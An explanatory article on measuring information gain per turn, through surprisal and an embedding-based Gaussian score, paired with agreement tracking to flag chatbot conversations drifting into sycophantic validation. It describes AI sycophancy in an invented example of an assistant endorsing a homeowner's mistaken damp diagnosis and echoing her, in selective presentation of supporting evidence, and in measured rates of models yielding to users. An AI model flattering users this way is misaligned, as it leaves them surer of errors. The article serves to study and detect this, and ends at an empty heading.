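# Measuring information gain per turn to detect conversations that have stopped informing the user

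## What it means for a reply to inform someone

Information gain per turn measures how much a turn, meaning one user message and the assistant's reply, reduces uncertainty about what the user wants to know. Assistants built on large language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece, can keep up a fluent conversation long after they have stopped reducing that uncertainty. They also tend to agree with users. Research on dialogue evaluation addresses the lack of new content, and research on AI safety addresses the excessive agreement. The two occurring together may be a warning sign.

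In an invented conversation, a homeowner asks why one wall of her living room is damp. Her gutter is blocked, but nobody has checked it. The assistant lists eight possible causes: four plumbing leaks and four ways for water to get in from outside. She adds that the patch grows after rain, and the assistant points out that a plumbing leak wouldn't get worse with rain, which leaves rising damp, a blocked gutter, cracked render and a failed window seal. Then she says that her neighbour had rising damp and she is fairly sure she has it too. The assistant agrees that this sounds likely and says she knows the house best. When she mentions a quote for a chemical barrier, the assistant calls it a sensible, decisive step. She writes that she is glad to have got to the bottom of it, and the assistant restates her diagnosis slightly more warmly.

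The proposal is to have software flag a conversation when the new content in the assistant's replies falls while its agreement with the user rises. Tracking only one of these would flag many good conversations, because new content also falls when the user has her answer and is saying thank you, and agreement also rises when she has worked something out correctly. Whether tracking both does better depends on what "new content" is supposed to measure, because the everyday word "inform" covers several things that don't always occur together.

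### Counting in bits

The units come from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, a paper about telegraphs, telephones and other channels. Entropy is the average uncertainty of a probability distribution. For possible answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the result is in bits. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.) Suppose the homeowner starts with the eight causes and no reason to prefer any of them. Each has probability 1/8, the logarithm of 1/8 to base 2 is −3, and the sum comes to 3 bits. Three well-chosen yes-or-no questions would settle the matter. For a given number of answers this even spread is the most uncertain state there is, and entropy drops to zero only when one answer is certain.

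A reply's information gain is the amount by which it reduces uncertainty about a question. Suppose a problem has eight equally likely causes, and the assistant's remark about rain rules out four of them. Uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 2, so the gain is 1 bit. If the assistant repeats the remark a turn later, the same four causes remain and the gain is zero.

*Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing, 2026) expresses this arithmetic as the logarithm of a ratio, the number of "possible worlds" remaining before a reply over the number remaining after it. That gives log₂(8/4) = 1 for the remark about rain and log₂(4/4) = 0 for its repetition. The gains add up, so replies that cut eight causes to four, then two, then one provide 3 bits in total, which is all the initial uncertainty. The paper offers the formula only as an idealised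 analogy. It assumes that evidence only rules answers out and that the remaining answers stay equally likely. It also requires a list of possible answers, which real conversations do not provide.

Surprisal, also measured in bits, is the negative log probability that a language model gives to a word or text in its context. A word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit. People confuse surprisal with entropy because entropy is the average surprisal over everything that might come next. But a model's surprisal depends on wording, so it can rise without any information gain about the question. For example, if the assistant writes "the masonry is weeping" instead of "the wall is damp", surprisal rises sharply, but the reply rules out no possible cause of the damp.

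Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his theory of information, calling it "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Weaver noted in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction* that a message full of meaning and one of pure nonsense can therefore carry exactly the same amount of information. This is acceptable when designing a cable, but not when trying to tell whether a chatbot is still useful.

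### Four things "informing" can mean

Text novelty is how far a reply's wording or meaning differs from what was said before, whether or not the reply is relevant or true. If the assistant had responded to the homeowner's comments about her neighbour with two paragraphs on salt in the brickwork of Venetian palaces, nearly all of it would have been new to the conversation, but it would not have helped her decide what was wrong with her wall.

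Relevant new content is new to the conversation and bears on what the user wants to know. He and colleagues call its accumulation over a conversation "semantic progress". By their definition, an irrelevant item adds nothing, and an item never adds more, and usually adds less, when it follows similar material. A reply explaining that rising damp seldom climbs much more than a metre, and that a patch near the ceiling points to the gutter, would make good semantic progress. If the homeowner is a retired building surveyor, the reply is just as new to the conversation and just as relevant, but it doesn't change her beliefs.

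Belief change is how far a reply moves the user's probabilities, in any direction. Baldi (2002), in *A Computational Theory of Surprise*, argued that Shannon's theory does not address relevance or surprise, and defined surprise through the relative entropy between an observer's beliefs before and after seeing the data. One common form, with p for the earlier beliefs and q for the later ones, is Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/pᵢ). It is zero when the beliefs stay the same and positive otherwise. The assistant's endorsement of rising damp could score very high on this measure while making the homeowner's beliefs less accurate. For example, it might have moved the homeowner from even odds among four causes to 97 per cent for rising damp and 1 per cent for each of the others.

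She needed progress toward the truth, meaning a rise in the probability she gives to the true answer. The table compares the agreeing reply with a correcting reply that has the opposite effect, moving a homeowner who is 97 per cent sure of rising damp back to giving each of the four causes equal probability.

| | Agreeing reply | Correcting reply |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rising damp | 25% → 97% | 97% → 25% |
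| Probability of the blocked gutter (true) | 25% → 1% | 1% → 25% |
| Information gain (fall in entropy) | +1.8 bits | −1.8 bits |
| Belief change (relative entropy) | 1.8 bits | 3.0 bits |

If we judge the replies by how much they reduced the homeowner's uncertainty, the agreeing reply informed her and the correcting reply left her less informed. This is consistent with Shannon's proof that learning one thing never raises uncertainty about another *on average*, because a single reply can still raise it, and a good correction of a confident mistake usually will. Scoring replies by lost uncertainty would therefore reward an assistant for making people surer of their errors, even if we could measure the uncertainty in their minds perfectly.

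Philosophers disagree about whether information has to be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005), Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap held in 1952 that it does not. In their theory, a sentence carries more information the less likely it is to be true, and one of their measures is log₂(1/p). By that measure, asserting one of eight equally likely causes carries 3 bits whether or not it is the right one, and a self-contradiction carries an infinite amount. They knowingly set aside what they called the "amount of psychological information for the person P", which is roughly what belief change is meant to measure. Luciano Floridi's later theory counts only truthful data as information, so a contradiction no longer carries an infinite amount.

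Requiring information to be true has an odd consequence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a caterer for an event that exactly 200 guests will attend. The statement that 201 will come is false and the statement that between 100 and 200 will come is true, yet the false one is more informative. Whether a chatbot's reply brings the user closer to the truth therefore depends on how the question is framed. The answer 201 is progress if the caterer needs to know roughly how many plates to hire, but not if the caterer needs the exact headcount.

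A reply can move someone closer to the truth without containing any new text. Suppose an assistant suggests early on that a homeowner check her gutter, and she skims past the advice. When the assistant later repeats it word for word, she notices it and fetches a ladder to check.

### What a transcript can show

Software that monitors conversations usually has only the text. That is enough to measure text novelty by comparing a reply with what came before it. Relevance is harder to measure because it requires judging what the user wants, but the software can compare the reply with the user's written question.

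Belief change happens in the user's head, and a transcript holds only clues to it. If the homeowner writes back to ask how to reach a gutter above a conservatory, she has probably taken the point, but if she writes "thanks, that makes sense", she may have learned something, known it already, or just be polite. The score from He and colleagues credits the assistant only for what its answers add after the user has spoken. They describe it as a transcript-level proxy that is not meant to equal the user's own change of belief, since she may know things she never typed.

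Whether a reply is true is even harder to judge, because that depends on the state of the gutter, which the conversation can't reveal. A monitor could look up claims that have a public answer, but this is a separate task from measuring how much a reply adds. The score from He and colleagues does not assess factual correctness. It is also designed never to fall, so a misleading reply may add nothing but cannot lower the total, even though a person's understanding of a subject can get worse.

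An alarm built on transcripts uses text novelty or relevant new content as a proxy for what the user learns. The proxy seems reasonable for detecting repetition, since an assistant that has added nothing relevant for five turns is unlikely to be teaching much. It is much less reliable for showing that the user is still learning, because a user can get a steady supply of new, relevant material and still learn nothing, or learn something false.

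### Sycophancy, drift and agreement that is deserved

The other half of the proposal concerns agreement. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm the user beyond what the facts or the user's interests support, though researchers often use the word more loosely. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts, 94.3 per cent of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. The experts also rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The ordering of behaviours by the group's average ratings had a reliability of 0.96, but a single expert's ratings had a reliability of 0.18. One person's labels are therefore an unreliable basis for training an agreement detector.

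Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter test in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*. The user must give a cue, such as a stated belief, the response must shift toward it, and the shift must compromise what they call epistemic integrity, for instance by dropping a relevant alternative or leaving a shaky premise unchallenged. Warmth and genuine agreement do not count by themselves. The homeowner's conversation meets the test at the third reply, where she cites her neighbour and the assistant adopts her view, dropping three alternatives although no evidence has come in against them.

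Validation drift is a conversation's gradual move from informing the user to affirming what the user already thinks. It often ends in the echo, a reply that restates the user's own claim in other words. Ye and colleagues describe a similar pattern from earlier research, in which a model under pressure from the user softens a correct assessment over successive turns, though no single response reverses it. Someone grading those replies one at a time could pass all of them, which is the best reason to track a measure from turn to turn.

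Agreement is not a fault when the user is right. The experts rated "aligns with user beliefs when they are factually accurate" as non-sycophantic, at about −0.6, though their ratings varied a good deal. However, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that a model's change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. If the homeowner had reported that a surveyor found the tell-tale tide mark of rising damp, the assistant would have done well to move toward her view, whether or not the gutter was blocked. Her neighbour's wall is weak evidence, and giving it so much weight would have been a mistake even if she had been correct.

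Lucky agreement occurs in experiments. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) compared how far models shifted toward the user with how far they should have shifted on the same evidence under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. When a model had been underreacting to the evidence, sycophancy brought it closer to the rational answer in all but one case. The researchers regard this as one distortion accidentally cancelling another, and it seems wrong to credit the model with better reasoning.

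An alarm that penalised all agreement would also push developers toward stubborn assistants. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models changed their answers to factual questions when the prompt contained a conflicting claim, which was correct in half the cases. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 per cent of the time. When the same suggestions came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 27 and 98 per cent. Opus gave way to users less often, but it was also far less willing to accept a well-supported correction. The risk of encouraging such stubbornness is a large part of the case for having the alarm count agreement only when new content also falls.

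That tie also has a drawback. Among the behaviours that Ye and colleagues put to the experts, presenting information selectively to support the user's stated opinion scored 1.75, the same as unwarranted praise. An assistant that did this with the homeowner might mention a tide mark in one reply, salt deposits in the next and the age of the house after that, all of it new, relevant and supportive of rising damp. Her confidence would rise with every turn, but the amount of new content would never fall, so the proposed alarm would miss this case of validation drift.

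## Counting the new bits in each reply

In *Quantifying Information Gain and Redundancy in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Gorle, Yadav and Weissman (2025) proposed a way to count, in bits, what each reply adds. They presented it in December 2025 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Their first metric, Information Gain per Turn (IGT), is the new information a model's response contributes at each turn. The second, Token Waste Ratio (TWR), is the fraction of a response that is redundant given the conversation so far. A token is the unit of text that language models read and write, either a word or a piece of one.

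The name of the first metric, IGT, can be confused with information gain about a question. *Ask to Be Sure* (2026), a paper on assistants that make recommendations, defines the gain from a turn as the uncertainty before the assistant's message minus the uncertainty after the user has answered it. By that definition, a clarifying question that contains no facts can score well, because the user's answer narrows the choice. IGT counts only what the response itself contributes.

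Researchers commonly estimate the bits in a text by having a language model score it and adding up the surprisals of its tokens, as *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026) does for Spanish words that the model splits into several pieces. They can score a reply twice, once on its own and once with the conversation as context. The difference between the two scores is what the history had already supplied:

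new bits = bits of the reply on its own − bits supplied by the history

Maës, Blache and Becerra-Bonache (2022), in *Shared knowledge in natural conversations*, use this equation for human speech, and it gives a simple picture of why IGT and TWR pull in opposite directions. If the waste ratio is the share of a reply's bits that the history supplies, then

new bits = bits of the reply on its own × (1 − waste ratio)

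For replies of similar size, more waste means less new information. Size matters too, since a 200-bit reply that is 80 per cent waste still has 40 new bits, twice as many as a 20-bit reply with no waste. Gorle and colleagues derive their own version of the link between waste and new information from data-processing arguments, which rest on a theorem that reworking data cannot increase the information it carries about its source. An assistant that only rephrases earlier turns may make them clearer, but it cannot add facts about the homeowner's wall that those turns did not contain.

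### A worked example

Suppose the assistant has told the homeowner, "Check the gutter first." She replies that water pours over the edge of the gutter in every storm, and asks whether her problem is rising damp or the gutter. The probabilities that follow are invented.

If the assistant now repeats its earlier sentence, a scoring model that has seen the conversation might give the four words probabilities of 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2. Their surprisals are 2, 1, 1 and 1 bits, or 5 in total. Without the conversation, the same words might have probabilities of 1/64, 1/4, 1/1024 and 1/16, for a total of 22 bits. The conversation had already supplied 17 of those 22 bits, so the waste ratio is 77 per cent. The table compares this repetition with an irrelevant remark and a direct answer.

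| Next reply | Bits on its own | Bits given the history | Waste ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Check the gutter first." (repeated) | 22 | 5 | 77% |
| "Otters sleep holding hands." | 26 | 30 | below zero |
| "It's the gutter." | 19 | 2 | 89% |

The repetition scores low, as it should, but the reply about otters scores six times as many new bits as the repetition and fifteen times as many as the answer. The history's contribution is negative because the talk of damp walls made that reply less likely than it would have been on its own. The same thing happened in a spoken French conversation about exams that Maës and colleagues analysed, where the remark "la flemme" (roughly, "couldn't be bothered") scored 1.03 on its own and 1.38 in context. Four tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 65,536 would score even higher than the otter reply, at least 64 bits on average, whichever model did the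 scoring.

The direct answer has the opposite problem, because settling a question with two equally likely answers takes only 1 bit, however much depends on it. In the table, that bit comes from "the", where the alternative was "rising", and the other bit comes from opening with "It's". After those two words, "gutter" is practically certain, so it adds almost no bits. The direct answer therefore has a higher waste ratio than the repetition, although only the direct answer resolves the homeowner's question.

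A deeper problem is that the scoring model may find a reply predictable when the homeowner does not. A model trained on plenty of text about damp can predict the verdict as soon as she mentions the overflowing gutter, though she may not have drawn that conclusion herself. The stronger her evidence, the more predictable the right verdict becomes to the model. Bits measure how unpredictable a text is to a particular model, which is a form of text novelty. Weighting the score by relevance to the question, as He and colleagues do with their own measure, would lower the score of the irrelevant text about otters but would not raise the score of the short answer.

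### What the metrics found in chatbots

Gorle and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, which were released between March 2023 and May 2024 and are now several generations old. Their four main studies covered controlled questions and answers, a comparison of models, decoding settings, and capacity under stress. IGT fell when a conversation received no new information, as it must if it is to be used to detect stalled conversations.

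TWR rose under deterministic decoding, in which a model always picks the most likely next token instead of sampling among several. This is a problem for monitoring because an operator who switched to deterministic decoding could raise the waste ratio across all conversations while the users and their questions stayed the same. Sampling makes text less predictable without giving the model more knowledge to pass on.

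The capacity study used an upper bound, C_int, on how much one turn can convey in a two-way exchange that depends on context. The models stayed well below it, which the researchers attribute to repetition and forgetting. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026) gives a cruder limit, in which a token from a finite set can carry at most the base-2 logarithm of the set's size. With 65,536 possible tokens, the limit is 16 bits per token, or 800 bits for a fifty-token reply. Only text that looked random would reach it, so falling short of a limit of this kind doesn't indicate a bad reply.

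In one diagnostic, conversations made up of unrelated questions had an IGT no lower than a baseline with no history. Length alone therefore does not seem to lower the score, which is encouraging for an alarm that has to run on long conversations. The result also suggests that drift could go undetected, because a user who keeps changing the subject could keep IGT high while the assistant endorsed her opinion on each one. A second diagnostic injected filler to quantify the trade-off between tokens that carry content and tokens that only connect it. Neither metric accounts for whether a reply agrees with the user.

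Newer models also repeat themselves. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) checked conversations with models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 against a list of useful items, crediting each item only once. When users gave no new information about their intent, the redundancy rate rose from 44.2 per cent at turn 4 to 59.2 per cent at turn 12. When users did clarify what they wanted, it rose from 36.2 per cent to 77.4 per cent over the same turns, because the models were running out of items to add. High redundancy can therefore mean that the assistant has already given the user the useful information.

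Diminishing returns also appear when two models talk to each other, with no user to please. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025), a large Llama model questioned a small one for three rounds about long medical documents. The small model's summaries carried more information when the large one could ask a follow-up, but a third round brought no further improvement.

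Waste is also not a dependable sign of failure. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) uses a different ratio, the cost of an AI agent's wasted output divided by the cost of all its audited output. For all six models, failed attempts generally had more waste than successful ones in their visible responses and tool calls. In the private reasoning of one model, Kimi K3, however, successful attempts had more waste. There was no clear trade-off between waste and success across models and benchmarks.

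### Surprisal in human conversation

A fall in bits would be a clear warning if conversations that still inform the user conveyed information at a steady rate. Genzel and Charniak (2002), in *Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*, proposed that written text has such a rate. Earlier sentences make later ones easier to predict, so if the rate in context is constant, later sentences must be harder to predict on their own. Their evidence came from n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. Verma, Tomlin and Klein (2023), in *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text*, repeated the test with neural language models and found no clear evidence of a constant rate.

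The pattern is less consistent in dialogue. Giulianelli, Sinclair and Fernández (2021), in *Is Information Density Uniform in Task-Oriented Dialogues?*, scored each message on its own in two collections of conversations, looking for the predicted rise in information density. In the first, one person guided another along a route on a map. They found no rise over whole dialogues. Density did rise within the stretches about a single landmark, but only after they removed turns such as "okay" and "mm-hmm", and the rise came from the people giving instructions. In the second collection, pairs of players typed messages to work out which photographs they had in common, and density rose over the whole game. Whether a conversation shows a trend seems to depend on where the analyst divides it and which turns the analyst removes.

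People who understand each other well can be very predictable. In one photograph game, the players referred to the same picture four times. "Man eating slice of pizza" scored 0.69, a longer second description 0.78, "pizza eater" 0.91 and "pizza" 0.67. By the fourth time, the pair had a shared name for the picture and needed only one word, but that word scored lowest. Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *Construction Repetition Reduces Information Rate in Dialogue*, treat repeated phrases generally as an effective way to communicate with little effort.

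According to Maës and colleagues, Yang Xu and David Reitter reported in 2016 that the information content of the person who introduces a topic starts high and falls, while the partner's starts low and rises, so the two converge. Maës and colleagues looked for this pattern in a collection of free conversations in French, 16 of which an expert had divided into topics. They found the fall in the person who introduced the topic but no rise in the partner, so they could not confirm the convergence. An alarm therefore could not safely assume that scores normally converge, or treat a lack of convergence as a fault.

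The type of conversation matters as well. Chaiyakul, Rosen and Dale (2025), in *Large Language Model Discourse Dynamics*, had chatbots debate a claim, explain it or seek consensus on it, and measured how similar in meaning the words of each turn were to those of other turns. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, these patterns alone identified the task 63 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance, and debates were the easiest to identify. A threshold tuned on debates would probably misjudge conversations in which two parties are working towards agreement.

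The numbers also depend on the scoring model. Giulianelli and colleagues used GPT-2, an early language model, which they first tuned on dialogue. Their figures imply that a word in the map conversations carried about 9.8 bits before the tuning and 5.6 bits after it. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, however, swapping the scoring model shifted every estimate by a fixed amount and did not change the trend. Context also makes a large difference. In German text, *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) found that the average jump in surprisal at the first word of a new sentence shrank from 18.4 to 4.4 once the model had the preceding discourse. A monitor should therefore keep one scoring model, give it the whole conversation, and compare each reply with earlier ones from the same conversation instead of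 with a universal standard.

### Looking for the informative moments

Even a well-calibrated score is of little use if it is highest on words that don't inform the listener. In the French conversations studied by Maës and colleagues, most of the highest-scoring words were nouns, especially proper nouns. Many were nearby places or people whom both speakers already knew, so they told the listener nothing even though the model had not predicted them. Peaks also tended to occur near changes of topic. The more sensitive of two detection methods caught 65 per cent of those changes, allowing a small margin, but only 17 per cent of its detections were correct. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024), a study of 1,469 Zoom conversations, treated changes of topic as a nuisance. It used a more conservative sample of uninterrupted speech, because a new speaker who changes the subject can produce anomalous levels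 of surprise.

Low scores are hard to interpret because so much ordinary talk carries little information. In *Locating strongly informative utterances in conversation using multimodal cues*, Maës, Blache and Becerra-Bonache (2025) labelled stretches of speech between short pauses. Only 7.6 per cent conveyed major new information, and 73.4 per cent conveyed little or none. These percentages do not apply to chatbot replies, which are much longer, but they are a good reason not to flag a conversation over a single uninformative turn. The researchers also argue that new information enters two people's shared knowledge only if the listener understands it and takes an interest.

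In the most direct test of surprisal, Maës, Boudraa and colleagues (2024), in *Did You Get It?*, asked four experts to label each utterance in 27 passages as carrying major information, secondary information, or little to none. The utterances' average surprisals did not correlate with the labels. The distribution of averages was almost the same for all three labels, and the peaks in surprisal fell mostly among utterances the experts considered uninformative. The small scoring model partly explains these results, and a current model would assign high surprisal to fewer place names.

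Disagreement among the experts does not explain the result, because their labels could be predicted from what the utterances meant, though not from how surprising the words were. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the experts agreed with one another at only 0.34 across the three labels, or 0.45 when the choice was between some information and none. But a method that ignored surprisal reached about 0.55 on the simpler choice, measured against a merged version of the same labels. The researchers had a language model summarise each passage, then marked the utterances closest in meaning to the summary as informative.

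## Scoring new content with embeddings

He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing measure semantic progress by comparing meanings instead of word probabilities. They represent texts as embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together when the texts have similar meanings. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. A reply scores well if its sentences lie close to the user's message and point in directions that the assistant's earlier sentences did not cover.

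### Separating the answer from the question

A user's message can narrow down the answer too. Suppose the homeowner, with eight possible causes still open, mentions that a plumber has tested the pipes and found no leak. That rules out the four plumbing causes, a gain of 1 bit. The assistant replies that the patch is too high for rising damp and nowhere near a window, which leaves two causes and adds another bit. The chain rule of information theory splits the turn's 2 bits exactly:

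gain from the turn = gain from the message + gain from the reply, given the message

He and colleagues keep only the second term, so in this example the assistant scores 1 bit. If it had replied "So it isn't the plumbing," it would have scored zero, because her message had already ruled out the same four causes.

Real conversations don't come with a list of causes, so the measure approximates the second term geometrically. It treats what the user wants to know as an unknown point in embedding space, and each sentence of a reply as a noisy measurement of that point along one direction. It models uncertainty about the point as a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) that starts equally wide in every direction. Each sentence narrows the distribution along that sentence's direction.

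### The calculation

The software first splits a reply at sentence ends and bullet points. Each piece must have at least 12 characters, so the reply "The gutter." falls one character short.

An embedding model then converts each sentence into a vector z and the user's latest message into a vector q. The sentence's relevance weight w is the cosine similarity between z and q. The software sets weights below 0.05 to zero, which removes irrelevant sentences. It can raise the similarity to a power to make the weighting stricter, but the default power is 1.

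A matrix J, the precision, records how narrow the distribution has become in each direction. At the start it equals 1/σ₀² in every direction, where σ₀² is the prior variance. After each reply the software adds one term per sentence:

J(new) = J(old) + Σ (wᵢ/σ²) zᵢzᵢᵀ

Here σ² is the noise variance, and a lower value makes every sentence count for more. The product zzᵀ is a matrix that raises the precision only along the direction of z. The reply's information gain is

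gain = ½ [ln det J(new) − ln det J(old)]

The determinant, det J, rises as the region where the unknown point plausibly lies shrinks. The gain is the logarithm of the ratio of that region's volume before the reply to its volume afterwards, so it is a continuous version of counting the possible worlds that remain. For a single sentence, the formula simplifies to ½ ln(1 + (w/σ²) zᵀJ⁻¹z), where zᵀJ⁻¹z is the remaining variance in the sentence's direction.

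### A worked example

In this example, the prior variance, the noise variance and every relevance weight are 1, and each sentence's embedding has length 1. The assistant tells the homeowner three times to check the gutter and then mentions the window seal. The embeddings of the gutter sentence and the window seal sentence are at right angles.

| Sentence | Precision, gutter direction | Precision, window direction | Gain in nats |
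|---|---|---|---|
| "Check the gutter first." | 1 → 2 | 1 | ½ ln 2 = 0.35 |
| "Check the gutter first." | 2 → 3 | 1 | ½ ln(3/2) = 0.20 |
| "Check the gutter first." | 3 → 4 | 1 | ½ ln(4/3) = 0.14 |
| "The window seal may have failed." | 4 | 1 → 2 | ½ ln 2 = 0.35 |

The gains add up to ½ ln 8, or 1.04 nats, regardless of the order of the sentences. Rewording a repeated sentence raises its gain only slightly, a safeguard that surprisal lacks. A paraphrase with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the first sentence would gain 0.23 nats immediately after it, compared with 0.20 for an exact repeat.

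However, a repeated sentence always scores above zero. Ten copies of one sentence score a total of 1.20 nats, while ten unrelated sentences score 3.47. The default noise variance of 0.25 makes the discount steeper. With it, a fully relevant sentence scores 0.80 nats the first time and 0.29 the second.

With those settings, 0.80 nats is also the most that any sentence with an embedding of length 1 can score, however much of the question it settles. A list of eight unrelated possibilities, each with a relevance weight of 0.5, would score 4.4 nats, more than five times as much as "It's the gutter," even if that answer is all the homeowner needs. Like counting bits, the measure therefore gives short, decisive answers low scores.

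Equal uncertainty in every direction is a simplifying starting assumption. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) lists the log-determinant among 21 measures of how diverse a set of texts is, and notes that real text embeddings occupy a more structured, non-Gaussian space. The embeddings of unrelated sentences are seldom at exact right angles, so a new unrelated sentence will usually score somewhat lower than in the table.

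He and colleagues do not claim that uncertainty about meaning is Gaussian. They also justify the formula by noting that a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same covariance (the matrix that describes its spread in every direction). The log-determinant therefore approximates an upper limit on how much a reply's sentences could reveal. This justification is weaker than it may seem, because the limit can be high even when a reply reveals very little.

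Because the score discounts material similar to earlier content, gains tend to fall during a long conversation about one subject, such as a damp wall, even if every reply is useful. A decline alone is therefore not enough reason to raise an alarm.

### Agreement with preferences

He and colleagues tested whether the measure could pick the better of two conversations. They added up the gains in each and predicted that people would prefer the one with the higher total. They ran the same test on six language models acting as judges. Guessing would have been right about half the time.

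| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Gaussian measure | Six model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Expert votes | 84.03% | 72.27–81.93% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes | 65.80% | 60.19–66.42% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4's ratings | 71.64% | 69.16–71.43% |

These are good results for a formula that ignores tone, style and correctness. However, the comparison put the judges at a disadvantage, because each had to score every conversation with a whole number from 1 to 10, without explanation, and the researchers counted equal scores for a pair as an error. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 compared the two answers directly and agreed with the experts on 85 per cent of MT-Bench votes, excluding ties. The experts agreed with one another on 81 per cent. The two studies computed agreement slightly differently, but 84 per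 cent is evidently close to the rate at which people agree with one another.

MT-Bench is also a fairly easy test for a measure of repetition. It has 80 questions with one follow-up each, and the answers came from six models of very uneven ability, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70 per cent for closely matched models to nearly 100 per cent for the most mismatched. Some of the answers repeat themselves more obviously than a 2026 model is likely to. When one user asked for three examples of how the US central bank's bond purchases affect daily life, each of LLaMA-13B's examples was some version of "increasing the money supply".

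*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to rate responses from 17 models for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The 71.64 per cent result on UltraFeedback therefore measures agreement between two automatic methods, not agreement with human preferences.

Length may explain part of the measure's success. The measure adds up gains over sentences, so a longer answer has more chances to increase its score, and people often favour longer answers. Arena, which runs the Chatbot Arena platform, found that length influenced votes more than any other style feature. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, by Hu, Song and colleagues, divides a response's win rate with model judges into desirability, which covers qualities such as correctness, and "information mass", which depends on length. A measure of new content could track information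 mass rather than desirability and still do well.

To test whether embedding similarity alone explained the results, He and colleagues tried a baseline that added up the cosine similarity between each response and the conversation so far. On MT-Bench pairs with a clear majority preference, it matched that preference 44.5 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. They conclude that the running record and the discount for repetition are essential. But the baseline adds one number per turn, however many sentences the reply has, so it lacks the Gaussian measure's link to length as well as those two features. Always choosing the longer answer would have been a more informative baseline, but the comparison does not include it.

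Speed is a clearer advantage. On a laptop, the default model scored 100 MT-Bench pairs in 86 seconds, or about a fifth of a second per reply, while the hosted judges took between 132 and 633 seconds. That is fast enough that an operator could score every reply in every conversation. Larger embedding models hardly helped. One with 32 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) reached 85.29 per cent, and one with 4 billion reached 84.83 per cent. A 2-million-parameter model that needs no graphics chip reached 80.25 per cent.

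Whether the scores would detect a stalled conversation is a separate matter, which votes for the better of two answers cannot settle.

### Padding and repetition

The padding test is more relevant to an alarm, and it shows that length alone adds little to the score. He et al. took 100 responses from UltraFeedback and added text up to twice the length of the original. With a 23-million-parameter embedding model, irrelevant padding raised the score by 0.03 nats and redundant padding by 0.11, while new relevant material raised it by 5.70, roughly doubling the score.

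This result follows partly from how they built the test. They chose irrelevant padding with low embedding similarity to the question, and the relevance weights are based on the same similarity, so the padding was likely to score poorly. A harder test would use text that people judge irrelevant but that shares the question's vocabulary.

In the redundant-padding test, the researchers added two extra copies of every sentence to a response, and its score rose by only 2.5 per cent. The formula implies a far larger increase, because even a second copy of a fully relevant sentence scores 0.29 nats. The software may discard exact duplicates before scoring. If so, the test shows little about paraphrases, which are more likely than exact copies in a chatbot's replies.

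Zheng and colleagues tested model judges with paraphrased padding. They took 23 answers that contained numbered lists, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded copy in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded answer better 91.3 per cent of the time, compared with 8.7 per cent for GPT-4. The Gaussian measure could never score the shorter version higher, because extra sentences cannot lower a total. This is a weakness when choosing between answers, but it matters less for a monitor, which would measure how much each new reply adds. A reply of reworded points would still score lower than one with new points.

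He and colleagues also wrote artificial conversations so they could control when the new information stopped. In one, the assistant tried to identify one of 100 cities by asking yes-or-no questions, and the researchers computed the true gain by counting the cities left. From turn 5, one version of the assistant asked only questions whose answers it already had. The true gain dropped to zero, while the Gaussian gain fell clearly but stayed above zero. In a conversation about gardening, the replies between turns 5 and 10 were new, redundant or irrelevant. The gain dropped for the redundant and irrelevant replies and rose again when new advice resumed.

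This is the best evidence that the measure could serve as one of the two parts of an alarm. It responds within a conversation, it recovers, and it ranked whole conversations correctly by how many of their turns brought something new. Because the score doesn't settle at zero, an alarm would have to detect a drop from the conversation's own earlier level. The artificial conversations switched abruptly from new material to old, but validation drift is gradual, and a slow decline would be harder to distinguish from the ordinary decline in a long conversation on one subject.

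Some users want repetition, so a low gain can mean that the assistant did exactly what the user asked. One MT-Bench question asks for an explanation of economic indicators and government policy, and the follow-up is "Now, explain them again like I'm five." A good reply covers the same ground in simpler words, so it would have a low gain. He and colleagues intend the measure for information-seeking conversations and do not present it as a judgement of overall quality, but users can ask for repetition in those conversations too.

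### Falsehoods and corrections

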